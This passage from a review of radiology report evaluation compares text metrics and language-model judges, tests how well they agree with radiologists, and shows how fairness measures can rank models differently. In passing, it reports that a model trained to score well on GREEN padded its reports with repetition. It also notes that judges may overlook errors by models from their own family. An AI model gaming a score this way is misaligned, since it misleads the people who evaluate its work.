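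Marked up by hand in this way, the reference text has seven entities: heart, enlarged, small, left, pleural, effusion (present) and pneumothorax (absent). Text A has six and matches four of them: heart, left, pleural and pneumothorax. Its "effusion" does not match because it is labelled absent. Text B also has six but matches only "left" and "pneumothorax". The entity F1s are 8/13 for text A and 4/13 for text B. Text A reproduces one of the reference text's four relations ("left" modifies "pleural") and text B reproduces none, so the relation F1s are 2/7 and 0. The final scores are 0.45 for text A and 0.15 for text B.

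RadGraph-F1 counts as a clinical score, but it rates the wrong report higher here. It detects that the effusion is negated in text A, but it still compares entities by their words, so "cardiomegaly" does not match "heart enlarged". The result also depends on how strictly researchers match entities and relations. Three variants in Xu and colleagues' software gave 27.4, 24.8 and 17.6 out of 100 for the same model on the same test.

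RadCliQ combines several of these scores. Its developers used linear regression to predict how many errors radiologists would find in a report:

$$\text{RadCliQ} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{BLEU} + \beta_2\,\text{BERTScore} + \beta_3\,\text{CheXbert similarity} + \beta_4\,\text{RadGraph-F1}.$$

CheXbert similarity is the cosine similarity between the two texts' CheXbert outputs. RadCliQ predicts errors, so a lower score is better. RadCliQ has the weaknesses of the scores it combines, and readers cannot tell from the single number which of them raised or lowered it.

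Some researchers invert RadCliQ so that higher is better. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a public ranking of report-writing models, averages RadCliQ over a dataset and then reports 1/RadCliQ. Inverting the score changes the size of gaps between groups as well as their sign. Suppose two patient groups have average RadCliQ scores of 1.00 and 1.25. The inverted scores are 1.00 and 0.80, a gap of 0.20. If a worse model scored 2.00 and 2.25, the difference in predicted errors would be the same, but the inverted gap would be only 0.06. Inversion therefore makes a model look fairer when it serves both groups badly.

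### Language models as judges

A language model can also compare the two texts directly. GREEN, which Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced, uses a fairly small model trained on 100,000 comparisons by GPT-4. It lists the findings on which the texts agree and sorts the errors into six types: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference text does not make, and an omitted comparison. It also judges whether each error is clinically significant. Then

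$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}},$$

or 0 if nothing matches. If the judge reads everything correctly, text A has one match (no pneumothorax) and two significant errors, so it scores 0.33. Text B has three matches and no errors, so it scores 1. If the judge treated "trace" instead of "small" as a significant error of severity, text B would have two matches and one error, and would drop to 0.67.

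GREEN ignores every error that the judge classifies as insignificant, and a text with no matches gets the same score whether it has one error or six. Text A's 0.33 comes from a normal statement. Padding a report with such statements can therefore raise its score. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training a model to score well on GREEN made reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

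*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) leaves normal findings out of its score. Its judge gives each abnormal finding a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it should change treatment, 0.25 if it matters little, and 0 if it is harmless or expected. The score is the credit for correct findings minus the weight of false ones, divided by the total weight in the reference text. A further formula keeps negative results above −1. On this score, text A gets 0, the same as a blank template for a healthy patient, and text B gets 1.

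| Score | Text A (wrong) | Text B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| CheXpert F1 | 0 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| GREEN | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| CRIMSON | 0 | 1.00 |

CRIMSON's weights can depend on the patient's age. Calcium in the aorta is considered expected at 75, so a report isn't penalized for omitting it, but at 25 the same omission counts as an error. This makes clinical sense, but it means that CRIMSON scores for older and younger patients are based on different standards.

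Other judges count errors without turning them into a ratio. Corbière and colleagues' RadMatch splits both reports into single findings, matches them, and counts the significant findings that are missing, wrong or unsupported. If both of text A's omissions count as significant, text A has two errors and text B has none. A count is easy to interpret, but a report on a very sick patient has more opportunities for error than a report on a healthy one.

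Judges have weaknesses too. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that judges undercounted missing findings whenever a report had more than one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge may overlook the errors of models from its own family, and that judges can mistake polished writing for quality. Some judges also give different scores when they are rerun on the same reports. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran several judges five times on the same 50 pairs of reports. GREEN gave identical scores every time, while RadMatch did so for 10% of pairs at its default setting and 82% with random sampling switched off.

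Researchers also use judges for other medical texts, such as answers to clinical questions. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) cites MedHELM, a project in which a panel of language models agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. It also notes that AI raters tend to give higher marks than people.

### Agreement with radiologists' error counts

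To validate a text score, researchers ask radiologists to count the errors in a set of reports and check whether the score ranks the reports in the same order. The usual measure is Kendall's tau. For every pair of reports, the score and the radiologists either agree or disagree about which report is better, and

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in agreement} - \text{pairs in disagreement}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

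A version of Kendall's tau called $\tau_b$ corrects for ties. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random ranking gives about 0. Without ties, a value of 0.63 means that the two rankings put about 82% of pairs in the same order.

The most popular test set is ReXVal, in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 candidate reports, four for each of 50 MIMIC-CXR reference reports. Each candidate is an existing report on another patient, picked because it came closest to the reference on some automatic score. RadEvalX has 100 generated reports, and two radiologists agreed on the errors in each. RadEvalExpert has 624, written by three models for 208 X-ray studies. The table shows how well each score agrees with the total error counts, where higher is better. The ReXVal figures come from Ostmeier and colleagues, except the RadMatch figure, which comes from Corbière and colleagues. The rest are from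 Huang, Yang and colleagues.

| Score | ReXVal | RadEvalX | RadEvalExpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | – | – |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | – | – |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.45 (200 reports) |
| Number of findings in the two texts | – | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Radiologists with one another | 0.81 | – | – |

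The older scores look respectable on ReXVal and poor on RadEvalExpert, where the texts are real model output. RadGraph-F1 is close to useless there.

The last score in the table is a control that Huang, Yang and colleagues added. It counts the findings in both reports without checking whether they are correct, yet it beats GREEN on RadEvalExpert because longer reports contain more errors. ReXVal has the same problem. *RadRef* (2026) found that report length alone correlates with the radiologists' error counts at 0.55, about as well as ROUGE-L does. Much of the agreement in the ReXVal column could therefore reflect report length rather than quality.

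One way to avoid the problem of length is to compare only reports on the same X-ray. When Huang, Yang and colleagues did this on RadEvalExpert, the agreement of their own judge fell from 0.40 to 0.21 (by a slightly different formula), and the agreement of the finding count fell from 0.26 to 0.10. But measuring a gap between patient groups always involves comparing texts about different patients, so the problem returns whenever one group has longer reports.

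CheXbert F1 does even worse on RadEvalExpert. Across all 624 reports, Xu and colleagues found that a higher CheXbert F1 went with a slightly higher number of significant errors (a correlation of 0.07 in the wrong direction). But when they compared reports on the same X-ray and counted only omitted findings, its agreement with radiologists was 0.50, twice that of GREEN. Case mix may explain the contrast. Chen and colleagues found that CheXpert F1 tends to be higher for patients with more positive findings, and reports on those patients also leave more room for error.

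Baharoon and colleagues tested what the scores miss with 30 small ranking problems whose answers three radiologists had agreed on. GREEN ranked 10 correctly, CheXbert F1 and RadCliQ 8 each, RadGraph-F1 5, BLEU 4, and ROUGE-L 2. CheXbert F1 was wrong on all three problems about location, as expected for a score based on a list of diseases. CRIMSON was correct on all 30, but its developers also wrote the test.

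By 2026, the best judges came close to radiologists on some tests. On body CT reports, RadMatch's agreement with radiologists about significant errors was 0.45, compared with 0.40 among the radiologists themselves. This result reflects the radiologists' low agreement as much as RadMatch's ability. The radiologists agreed much more on total errors (0.69), so the difficulty lies in deciding which errors are significant, and GREEN's formula depends on that decision.

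Some of the apparent progress comes from the switch to counting. In 2024, Ostmeier and colleagues found that GREEN's error count reached 0.79 on ReXVal, the same as RadMatch now. A ratio is unlikely to track a count closely. When they tested the scores on predicting which of two reports radiologists preferred, the GREEN ratio was correct slightly more often than the count (62% against 57%), though with so few cases the difference could be chance.

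### Agreement within each patient group

All of these figures are averages over patients, and a score can be accurate on average but not for one group. Suppose a labelling tool reads 95% of findings correctly in reports on 900 younger patients and 75% in reports on 100 older ones, with the same number of findings per patient. Its overall accuracy is 93%, but a model that wrote equally good reports for everyone would seem to write worse ones for older patients.

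Checking Kendall's tau separately in each group would not be enough either. If a score ranked the reports perfectly within both groups but scored every report on an older patient 0.1 too low, tau would be 1 in both groups and the gap between the groups would still be wrong by 0.1. Fairness depends on equally good texts getting equal scores, whichever group the patient belongs to.

Few studies have tested whether labelling tools are equally accurate for different patient groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* warned that developers had validated these tools overall but not for each group separately. The most direct evidence comes from *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), in which a radiologist reread 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the CheXpert tool had labelled "No Finding". The label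 was least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40.

More older patients have something wrong, so a "No Finding" label will be mistaken more often for them even if the tool's error rates are the same at every age, just as a classifier's predictive value changes with prevalence. The result therefore does not show that the tool reads older patients' reports less well. The study also covers only one label from one rule-based tool, applied to reports written by radiologists. Still, anyone who uses this label to compare age groups is relying on data that are worse for one of the groups.

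The accuracy of automatic labelling also varies by disease. *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* reports that two radiologists checked 1,000 automatically labelled reports. The F1 for detecting a mentioned finding was 1.00 for pneumothorax and 0.76 for pneumonia. A patient group with more pneumonia would therefore get less reliable scores, even if the tool worked the same way for every patient.

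*ReXamine-Global* (2024) tests how well seven scores agree with experts in each of several countries, and whether the scores change when the reference text is rewritten in a standard style. Researchers could compare groups by sex, race and age in the same way, but there seems to be no published test like this for GREEN or the newer judges. The existing test sets are also too small. If ReXVal's patients resemble those in the MIMIC-CXR data that Chen and colleagues used, only nine or ten of its 50 reference texts are about Black patients.

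## How group scores become one disparity figure

Researchers usually want a single figure for how unequal the group scores are. The formula that produces this figure is called a disparity measure. Several are in use, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders even when the text score stays the same.

### The main formulas

Let $M_g$ be the group score of group $g$, $n_g$ its number of patients, and $\bar{M}$ the average over all patients. The simplest measures subtract the lowest group score from the highest or divide the highest by the lowest. The size-weighted deviation is the typical distance between a group score and the overall average, with larger groups counting for more:

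$$\sigma_w = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_g n_g\,(M_g - \bar{M})^2}{\sum_g n_g}}.$$

The worst-group score is the lowest score of any group. Two other formulas combine equality with average quality. The equity-scaled score divides the average by 1 plus the gap, and Fairness-Aware Performance (FAP) takes the average and subtracts $\lambda$ times the size-weighted deviation of the group scores.

In an invented example, group A has 800 patients, group B has 150 and group C has 50. Model 1 scores 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 for groups A, B and C, and model 2 scores 0.70, 0.54 and 0.54.

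| Measure | Formula | Model 1 | Model 2 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all patients | $\bar{M}$ | 0.675 | 0.668 | 1 |
| Highest minus lowest | $\max M_g - \min M_g$ | 0.20 | 0.16 | 2 |
| Ratio | $\max M_g / \min M_g$ | 1.40 | 1.30 | 2 |
| Size-weighted deviation | $\sigma_w$ | 0.054 | 0.064 | 1 |
| Worst-group score | $\min M_g$ | 0.50 | 0.54 | 2 |
| Equity-scaled score | $\bar{M}/(1 + \max M_g - \min M_g)$ | 0.563 | 0.576 | 2 |
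| FAP with $\lambda = 1$ | $\bar{M} - \lambda\sigma_w$ | 0.621 | 0.604 | 1 |

Model 2 does worse for the 150 patients in group B and better for the 50 in group C. Highest minus lowest improves because group C had the lowest score, and group B's loss doesn't affect this measure. The size-weighted deviation gets worse because group B has three times as many patients as group C. Nobody can settle mathematically whether a gain of 0.04 for 50 badly served patients is worth a loss of 0.06 for 150 others. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* warns that researchers can easily present whichever measure best supports their chosen conclusion.

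### Differences and ratios

Suppose the text score is the share of findings a report gets right, and a developer updates a model so that it scores higher for both groups.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score of group A | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Score of group B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Ratio of scores, A to B | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Ratio of errors, B to A | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The update reduces errors per 100 findings from 20 to 10 in group B's reports and from 10 to 4 in group A's. The difference between the groups shrinks by 40%, from 10 errors to 6, but group B's error rate goes from twice group A's to 2.5 times. The ratio grows because group A's errors fall by 60% and group B's by only 50%.

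Epidemiologists know well that the difference between two groups' rates can shrink while the ratio grows. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of prostate cancer deaths among Black and White men in the United States. Between 1990 and 2005, the difference between the two death rates fell from 42.3 to 31.3 per 100,000, while the ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38. Several studies had looked only at the ratio and concluded that the inequality was growing.

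Harper and colleagues illustrate the problem with using the ratio alone by imagining an intervention that cuts death rates to 2.2 per 100,000 for Black men and 1.0 for White men. Hardly anyone would die of the disease, but the ratio would be 2.2, slightly higher than in 1990. They argue that anyone who relies only on a ratio has implicitly accepted that equality is all that matters. A ratio can also improve when both groups' error rates rise. If an update raised the error rates in the table from 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.25 and 0.40, the error ratio would fall from 2 to 1.6.

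The difference has a similar weakness, since scores of 0.90 and 0.80 give the same difference as scores of 0.30 and 0.20. Still, *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education in Scotland and England & Wales compare?* cites a practical argument for using absolute differences from Mackenbach and colleagues, who would count a smaller absolute difference as a success because relative differences are harder to reduce while health is improving. The same argument seems to apply to models that improve every few months. The error ratio better reflects the patient's point of view, because someone in group B may reasonably ask why their report is 2.5 times as likely to be wrong on any given finding.

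*Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* (2013) notes that reviews of health inequality measurement typically recommend reporting both absolute and relative measures, though many studies use only relative ones. Studies of medical text tend to use only absolute measures. For example, Chen and colleagues and Bhosale and colleagues both use differences.

Anyone who wants a ratio has to choose between a ratio of scores and a ratio of errors. The two can move in opposite directions, as in the table, where the ratio of scores improves and the ratio of errors gets worse. This problem arises for any quantity with a fixed maximum. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025) give the example of vaccination in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, where one can count either the children who are vaccinated or those who are not. Differences avoid the problem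 because the gap in errors is the same size as the gap in scores.

A fixed maximum also limits how large a difference can be. If two groups of equal size average 0.50, their scores can differ by as much as 1. If they average 0.95, the scores can differ by at most 0.10. A better model may therefore have a smaller gap just because its higher average leaves less room for one. Permanyer and colleagues propose dividing the observed inequality by the largest inequality possible at that average. They tried this on hepatitis B vaccination rates across countries, as the average rate rose from near zero to 90%. Relative inequality fell throughout, absolute inequality rose and then fell, and their measure stayed level before it fell.

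In *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) studied how relative and absolute inequality relate to the overall level of health outcomes in 43 developing countries. They noted that there was no consensus on which kind of inequality is more meaningful.

### Large and small groups

Whether to weight groups by size is a separate choice, and it reverses a result in *FMBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which tested eight models on eye images with clinical reports. The table shows GREEN scores for reports by InternVL2-26B, a general-purpose model for images and text. The last column is the size-weighted deviation as a percentage of the average, $\sigma_w/\bar{M}$.

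| Attribute | Group scores | Highest minus lowest | Size-weighted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Asian 0.069, Black 0.101, White 0.114 | 0.045 | 11.5% |
| Preferred language | English 0.110, Spanish 0.161, other 0.031 | 0.130 | 8.0% |

The disparity by language is almost three times the disparity by race when measured as the highest group score minus the lowest, but the disparity by race is larger when measured as deviation weighted by group size.

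The likely reason is that few of the patients prefer a language other than English. *FairSeg* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar Harvard dataset of 10,000 eye patients, of whom 92.4% prefer English, 1.5% Spanish and 1% another language. With shares like these, the overall average is almost the same as the English speakers' score, so their deviation is close to zero. The other two groups are far from the average but carry little weight. By contrast, the smallest racial group in that dataset, Asian patients, makes up 9%. If every group counted equally, InternVL2's deviation would be about 53% for language and 20% for race, so the reversal comes from the weighting rather than from the switch to a deviation.

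Weighting by group size can hide very bad treatment of a small group. Suppose the reports for 1% of patients score zero and all the others get the same positive score. The size-weighted deviation is then 10% of the average, which is less than the figure for race in the table.

Harper and colleagues give arguments for and against weighting groups by size. If equality between racial groups is a goal in itself, it is hard to see why a group's size should matter. But groups matter because of the people in them, and equal weights make people in small groups count far more than people in large ones. In an unweighted comparison of American counties, each of the 20,000 residents of Lamoille County, Vermont, counts 500 times as much as each of the 10 million residents of Los Angeles County.

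They also show that the choice can reverse a trend. Between about 1970 and 2000, inequality in life expectancy between American counties rose by 21.2% on an unweighted measure and fell by 10.4% on a weighted one. (The two measures differ in other ways too. The unweighted one compares each county with the best county, and the weighted one compares logarithms with the national average.)

For checking whether a model fails a minority, the unweighted figure seems more useful, because a size-weighted one can look good just because the minority is small. But small groups also have the least certain scores, so random error inflates the gap between the highest and lowest scores. *Equity-Oriented Monitoring in the Context of Universal Health Coverage* adds that measures based on all groups, unlike comparisons of two groups, can reflect changes in group size over time, but may be harder to interpret.

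### The two versions of MFD

Chen and colleagues measure unfairness with what they call the Metric-aware Fairness Difference (MFD). In their description, MFD is the highest group score minus the lowest, calculated separately for each text score. Their equation is different:

$$\text{MFD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| s_i^{A} - s_i^{B} \right|,$$

where $s_i^{A}$ and $s_i^{B}$ are the text scores of the $i$-th "instance" in groups A and B. If an instance is a patient, the equation pairs each patient in one group with a patient in the other, takes the absolute difference within each pair, and averages the results.

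Suppose group A's two patients score 0.2 and 0.8, and group B's two patients score 0.8 and 0.2. Both groups average 0.5, so the highest average minus the lowest is zero. The equation gives (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. If group B's patients were listed in the opposite order, the equation would give zero.

The average of the absolute differences is never smaller than the difference between the averages, and is usually much larger. If the scores in both groups follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, the equation gives about 0.17 even though the model serves the groups equally well. This MFD therefore mostly measures how much scores vary from patient to patient. A training method that made the scores more uniform would lower it even if the gap between the groups stayed the same. The pairing is also impractical when groups differ in size. The MIMIC-CXR data that Chen and colleagues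 used contain more than three times as many White patients as Black patients, so most White patients would be unpaired.

The equation makes more sense if $i$ counts repeated runs, since Chen and colleagues ran each experiment at least five times. MFD would then be the average size of the gap over the runs. But gaps of +0.02 and −0.02 in alternate runs would still give 0.02 rather than zero, because the equation averages absolute values. It is unclear from the article which version produced the published figures.

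Comparing pairs of patients makes sense when there is a good reason to pair them. In a supplementary analysis, Bhosale and colleagues matched each patient with the most similar one from another group, requiring both to have the same CheXpert labels. A large difference within such pairs is harder to attribute to case mix.

### Levelling down

A developer could bring highest minus lowest to zero by levelling down, which means making group A's reports as bad as group B's. The ratio would then fall to 1 and the size-weighted deviation to zero. Chen and colleagues warn that achieving fairness through a significant decline in both groups' results would itself do harm.

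Harper and colleagues explain why this is a worse idea for health than for income. Money taken from the rich can pay for something for the poor, but health is not transferable. The same is true of report quality, since a worse report for a patient in group A does not help a patient in group B. They recommend no single measure, but point out that comparing every group with the best-off one signals an unwillingness to reduce inequality by harming healthier groups. The exception is when the best-off group itself gets worse, which is exactly when levelling down shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

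Even when nobody spoils reports on purpose, a model can have a small gap between groups because it writes poor reports for everyone. Bhosale and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, with LLaVA-Rad, a model trained for radiology. On GREEN, the gap by race was only 1.88 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.02 for LLaVA-Rad, but their average scores were 16.10 and 35.82 out of 100. Qwen2.5-7B's low scores limited how large its gap could be.

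Making one group's reports worse cannot raise the worst-group score. However, the worst-group score is 0.60 whether the two groups' scores are 0.60 and 0.60 or 0.60 and 0.90. This is acceptable to someone who cares only about the worst-off group, but a hospital would probably want to know about the second case.

Another approach is to combine accuracy and group fairness in one score. Tian and colleagues proposed an equity-scaled score for programs that trace structures in eye images. They argued that putting group fairness ahead of accuracy is not viable in crucial medical situations, and thought clinicians would find a single adjusted score easier to interpret than earlier fairness metrics. Bhosale and colleagues adapted the idea to generated text.

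### The equity-scaled score depends on the unit

The version of the equity-scaled score that Bhosale and colleagues use is

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\bar{M}}{1 + (\max M_g - \min M_g)}.$$

They enter GREEN scores as percentages. For race, Qwen2.5-7B gets 16.10/2.88 = 5.59 and LLaVA-Rad gets 35.82/9.02 = 3.97, so Qwen2.5-7B ranks higher. Putting the same scores on a 0-to-1 scale reverses the order.

| Model | ES, scores from 0 to 100 | ES, scores from 0 to 1 |
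|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | **5.59** | 0.158 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 3.97 | **0.332** |

This happens because the 1 in the denominator stays the same when the unit changes. With percentages, a gap of one point halves the score, and for larger gaps the formula is close to the average divided by the gap. With scores from 0 to 1, the denominator is never more than 2 and is usually close to 1, so the result is close to the average. For these two models, the order changes when the maximum score is about 32. LLaVA-Rad would rank higher on a scale from 0 to 10 and lower on a scale from 0 to 50, even though the reports would be identical.

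When scores are expressed as percentages, the equity-scaled score can also favour the levelling down it was meant to prevent. Reweighting, one of the methods compared, gives patients from small groups more influence during training. The reweighted model had an average GREEN score of 24.38 and a gap between men and women of 0.04 points. LLaVA-Rad had an average of 35.82 and a gap of 2.29. The overall average must lie between the two sexes' scores, so even the worse-served sex scored at least 33.5 with LLaVA-Rad, about nine points more than either sex scored with the reweighted model. Yet the equity-scaled score was 23.42 for the reweighted model and 10.88 for LLaVA-Rad. LLaVA-Rad's equity-scaled score would rise if its gap narrowed to 0.04 points, even if its average fell to 12.

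Bhosale and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They attribute some general-purpose models' high equity-scaled GREEN scores for race and age to small gaps combined with much worse overall performance, rather than to real gains in fairness. They also publish the averages and gaps separately, so readers can check the rankings.

Papers also use the name "equity-scaled" for different formulas. Tian and colleagues add up the gaps between each group's score and the overall score, so the penalty tends to grow with the number of groups. *FairMedFM* (2024), a comparison of medical imaging models, uses the standard deviation across groups instead. If four equally large groups score 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, the equity-scaled score is 0.60 with highest minus lowest in the denominator and 0.69 with the standard deviation.

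Other measures depend on the scale differently. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* explains that doubling everyone's risk changes absolute measures but not relative ones, while adding the same amount to everyone's risk changes relative measures but not absolute ones. BERTScore's optional rescaling changes both kinds because it subtracts a baseline from each score and then scales up the result. With a baseline of 0.80, raw group scores of 0.90 and 0.88 become 0.50 and 0.40. The difference grows from 0.02 to 0.10 and the ratio of scores from 1.02 to 1.25, even though the texts are the same. Only the ratio of the groups' shortfalls from 1 is unchanged, at 1.2.

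### Choosing how much equality counts

FAP does not have this problem with units. If all scores are multiplied by 100, the average and the deviation grow by the same factor, so the ranking of the models stays the same. But the ranking can depend on the weight $\lambda$, which sets how much average quality one would give up for a smaller deviation. Suppose model A has an average of 0.30 and a deviation of 0.02, and model B has an average of 0.34 and a deviation of 0.08. With $\lambda = 0.5$, FAP is 0.29 for A and 0.30 for B, so B ranks higher. With $\lambda = 1$, FAP is 0.28 for A and 0.26 for B, so A ranks higher.

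Classifiers involve a similar choice. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) calculates the overall value of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, from two measures of accuracy and one of fairness, and the result depends on the weight of each measure.

Wu and colleagues do not state which $\lambda$ they used, but their figures for generated reports fit a value of about 0.5. At that weight, the deviation has little effect. InternVL2's gap is 0.130 by language and only 0.045 by race, yet its FAP is nearly the same for both, at 0.105 for language and 0.102 for race.

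Some of their results for question answering do not seem to follow the formula. LLaVA-1.6-13B scored 0.218 for English speakers, 0.237 for Spanish speakers and 0.107 for speakers of other languages. If nearly all patients prefer English, as in the dataset Tian and colleagues describe, the weighted average is about 0.217 and FAP should be only slightly lower. The published value is 0.182, which is close to the plain average of the three groups, 0.187.

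### mFARM and its balance with accuracy

*mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) combines more components. It addresses a problem similar to levelling down, where a model can look fair by giving every patient the same cautious answer. The researchers took real cases from MIMIC-IV and wrote 13 versions of each, one with no race or gender and one for each combination of four races and three genders. Models then answered a yes/no question, such as whether the patient needed immediate treatment. This identity-swap test compares the probability of "yes" rather than written text, which the paper leaves to future work.

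Their fairness score has five parts:

- whether some groups get a higher or lower probability on average
- whether some groups' probabilities stray further than others' from the version with no identity
- whether the probabilities vary more within some groups
- whether the whole distribution has a different shape for some groups
- whether the effect of identity grows as the probability for the version with no identity rises

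The part that measures variation detects when groups have equal averages but unequal reliability. In one invented example, clinically identical patients get probabilities from 0.68 to 0.72 in group A and from 0.45 to 0.95 in group B, though both groups average 0.70.

For each part, they calculate

$$\text{fairness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} I(c)\, s_c,$$

where $C$ is the set of comparisons between groups, $s_c$ is the size of the difference in comparison $c$, and $I(c)$ is 1 if the difference is statistically significant and 0 if it is not. (Parts with more than one kind of comparison average the results.) The significance test keeps chance differences out, but it also means that a smaller test set can make a model look fairer. A difference that counts among the 1,020 triage cases might count as zero among the 273 cases in their other task, which was about prescribing opioids.

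The mFARM score is the geometric mean of the five parts, so that a good result on one cannot fully make up for a bad result on another. If any part is zero, the whole score is zero, as happened to the Qwen model on triage cases with very little clinical information. Finally, the Fairness-Accuracy Balance (FAB) is the harmonic mean of the mFARM score $F$ and the accuracy $a$:

$$\text{FAB} = \frac{2aF}{a + F}.$$

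A harmonic mean stays low if either component is low, so a model that performs equally badly for every group cannot score well. However, a combined score does not show which component changed. The table gives results on the triage task for two models before and after further training.

| Model | mFARM | Accuracy | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.660 |
| Qwen, retrained | 0.628 | 0.742 | 0.681 |
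| Mistral, original | 0.916 | 0.513 | 0.658 |
| Mistral, retrained | 0.675 | 0.732 | 0.702 |

After retraining, FAB rose for both models while fairness fell. The paper lists the original Mistral's fairness as 0.716 in one table and 0.916 in another, but only 0.916 is consistent with the published FAB of 0.658. Adappanavar and colleagues write that retraining raised accuracy with only minor variations in fairness. That would be true of Mistral if its fairness had started at 0.716 and dropped by 0.04, but from 0.916 it dropped by 0.24.

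Even so, the drop may not harm patients. Half of the triage cases were urgent, so the original Mistral's 51.3% accuracy was barely better than guessing. The original models also often gave the same answer to nearly every case.

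## Report-writing studies in which the scores disagree

Two text scores can disagree about fairness in three ways. They disagree in direction when one is higher for Black patients and the other is higher for White patients. They disagree in size when one shows a trivial gap and the other a large one. They disagree in their response to a remedy when retraining a model narrows the gap on one score and widens it on the other. Disagreement in direction is the most serious because it makes it unclear which patients need help, but the other two can also lead a developer to work on the wrong problem or release the wrong model.

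### Opposite directions

The clearest disagreement in direction comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested two tasks on MIMIC-CXR. R2Gen, a small model built for radiology, wrote reports from X-ray images. BART-large, a general language model, condensed a report's findings into an impression. They used 102,238 cases for training and 1,341 for testing.

They scored the texts with three versions of ROUGE (ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences) and with CheXpert precision (the share of the generated text's findings that are also in the reference text), recall (the share of the reference text's findings that are also in the generated text) and F1. The table shows which group usually did better.

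| Comparison | Higher ROUGE | Higher CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | Women |
| Under 65 and over | Under 65 | 65 and over |
| Black and White | Black | White |

The ROUGE pattern was the same on both tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. The CheXpert pattern held in 15 of 18 comparisons (three figures for each of three attributes on both tasks). Even if all three exceptions were comparisons by race, White patients would still have scored higher in three of the six comparisons by race.

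Both kinds of score were worse for men, so a researcher would reach the same conclusion about sex with either one. For age and race, the conclusion depends on which score the researcher uses.

The choice of metric also affects which intersectional group looks worst off. On CheXpert, Chen and colleagues found a larger gap between Black men and White women than between Black and White patients or between men and women, as expected, since Black men belong to the lower-scoring group on both attributes. On ROUGE, the lower-scoring groups are men and White patients, so the widest gap is probably between White men and Black women.

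BART dates from 2019 and R2Gen from 2020, and both are far weaker than the models that companies now offer to hospitals. Chen and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and again found significant differences between groups. But that model summarised research papers, which can't usefully be scored on a list of chest findings, so the result doesn't show whether word-overlap and clinical scores would still disagree for a larger model.

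### Gaps of different sizes

Bhosale and colleagues report the gaps between groups on four scores for LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model with 7 billion parameters. They also tested it on MIMIC-CXR, but the model wrote only the findings section of each report. All scores are out of 100, and each gap is the highest group score minus the lowest.

| Score | Average | Gap by race | Gap by age | Gap by sex |
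|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 38.17 | 6.22 | 3.61 | 0.36 |
| BLEU-4 | 15.40 | 6.20 | 3.39 | 0.23 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 29.80 | 6.20 | 19.97 | 2.23 |
| GREEN | 35.82 | 8.02 | 16.91 | 2.29 |

The best-served age group is ahead by 9% of the average score on BLEU-1 and by 67% on RadGraph-F1. A developer who looked only at BLEU-1 might decide that age is a minor issue.

The scores also rank the problems differently. On both versions of BLEU, the gap by race is nearly twice the gap by age. On RadGraph-F1 and GREEN, the gap by age is two to three times the gap by race. A team with time to fix one inequality would therefore start with race if it used BLEU and with age if it used a clinical score. (The age gaps are quite uncertain, because only 87 of the 2,000 test reports for which Bhosale and colleagues list group sizes were about patients under 45.)

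Clinical scores don't always show larger age gaps than word-overlap scores, so researchers can't simply allow for a consistent difference. Bhosale and colleagues repeated the test on PadChest, a set of chest X-rays with Spanish reports that ChatGPT had translated into English. The table gives LLaVA-Rad's age gap as a percentage of its average score.

| Score | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
|---|---|---|
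| BLEU-1 | 9% | 39% |
| BLEU-4 | 22% | 58% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 67% | 25% |
| GREEN | 47% | 79% |

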